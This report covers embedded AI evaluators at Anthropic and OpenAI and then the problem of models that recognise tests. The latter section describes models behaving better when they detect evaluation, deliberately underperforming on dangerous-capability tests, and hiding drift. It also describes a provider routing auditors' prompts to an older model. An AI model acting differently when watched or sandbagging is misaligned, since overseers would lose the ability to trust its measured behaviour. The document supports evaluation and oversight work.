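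Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training and speak directly to employees, but acknowledged that there were no standards yet for their access or reporting. By 15 October, a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require some redactions.

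OpenAI's programme began a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of the projects could reveal how a model changes during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow METR to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, where their work will include examining whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control. Apollo also gets access to training checkpoints, so both organisations could compare later versions of a model with a fixed earlier one.

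Transluce has narrower access, which it says is not comparable to employee-level access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. It may not publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also disclose which requests for further access OpenAI declined.

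Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

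Access to staff matters especially for small updates, because an evaluator can't ask for the checkpoint of an update they have never heard of, and employees are the people most likely to mention one. The OpenAI pilots are also limited by their fixed terms. The model Apollo examines during its four months may be quite different a few months later, when the team will have left unless the arrangement continues.

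The assessors' independence also affects how far their findings can be trusted. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

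The best evidence so far of what embedded evaluators add is about capability and comes from METR's work at Anthropic. METR judged that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That judgement depended on how much the models were speeding up work inside the company, which nobody could have measured by sending questions to Claude. Even with extensive internal data, the answer was unclear. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

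### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that signs of models recognising tests rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers suppressed this recognition, covert harmful behaviour increased.

Comparisons between versions can mislead if the share of tests that the model recognises as tests changes. If that share stays constant, it does little harm, because both results are too favourable in the same way. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of real conversations, recognises 20% of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.4%. If the next version misbehaves in 5% of real conversations but recognises 60% of tests, they will measure 2%, which looks like an improvement even though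 the model has become worse.

In the fine-tuning experiments, Jerry Kaplan found that Qwen's reasoning sometimes mentioned being tested. This happened on 11% to 15% of probes after medical training, but on 34% after training on risky financial advice. There was no sign that this distorted the results, since answers to the probes that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than answers to the others. The experiments could not rule out that a model was deliberately hiding its drift.

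A model that recognises a capability test can also distort the results. It might underperform on a test of dangerous skills if it worked out what a high score would lead to. Testers can therefore conclude that a model has a skill when it passes, but they can't be sure it lacks the skill when it fails. A pinned version or a hash can show that users have the same model the evaluators tested, but if that model recognised the tests, the results may never have described it accurately.

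A model is less likely to recognise the statistical tests as tests, since a request to continue a Wikipedia passage looks nothing like a safety evaluation. But a provider that recognised an auditor's prompts could route them to an older model, and the test would then find no change.

Embedded evaluators can reduce the problem by studying what models did during real internal work instead of posing artificial questions. Apollo Research (2026) also argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Internal readings did reveal the drift that Qwen's reasoning concealed, but they also shifted after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading, and harmful advice then added only about half as much again, yet the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse. An evaluator who saw only the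 reading would have flagged a harmless update.
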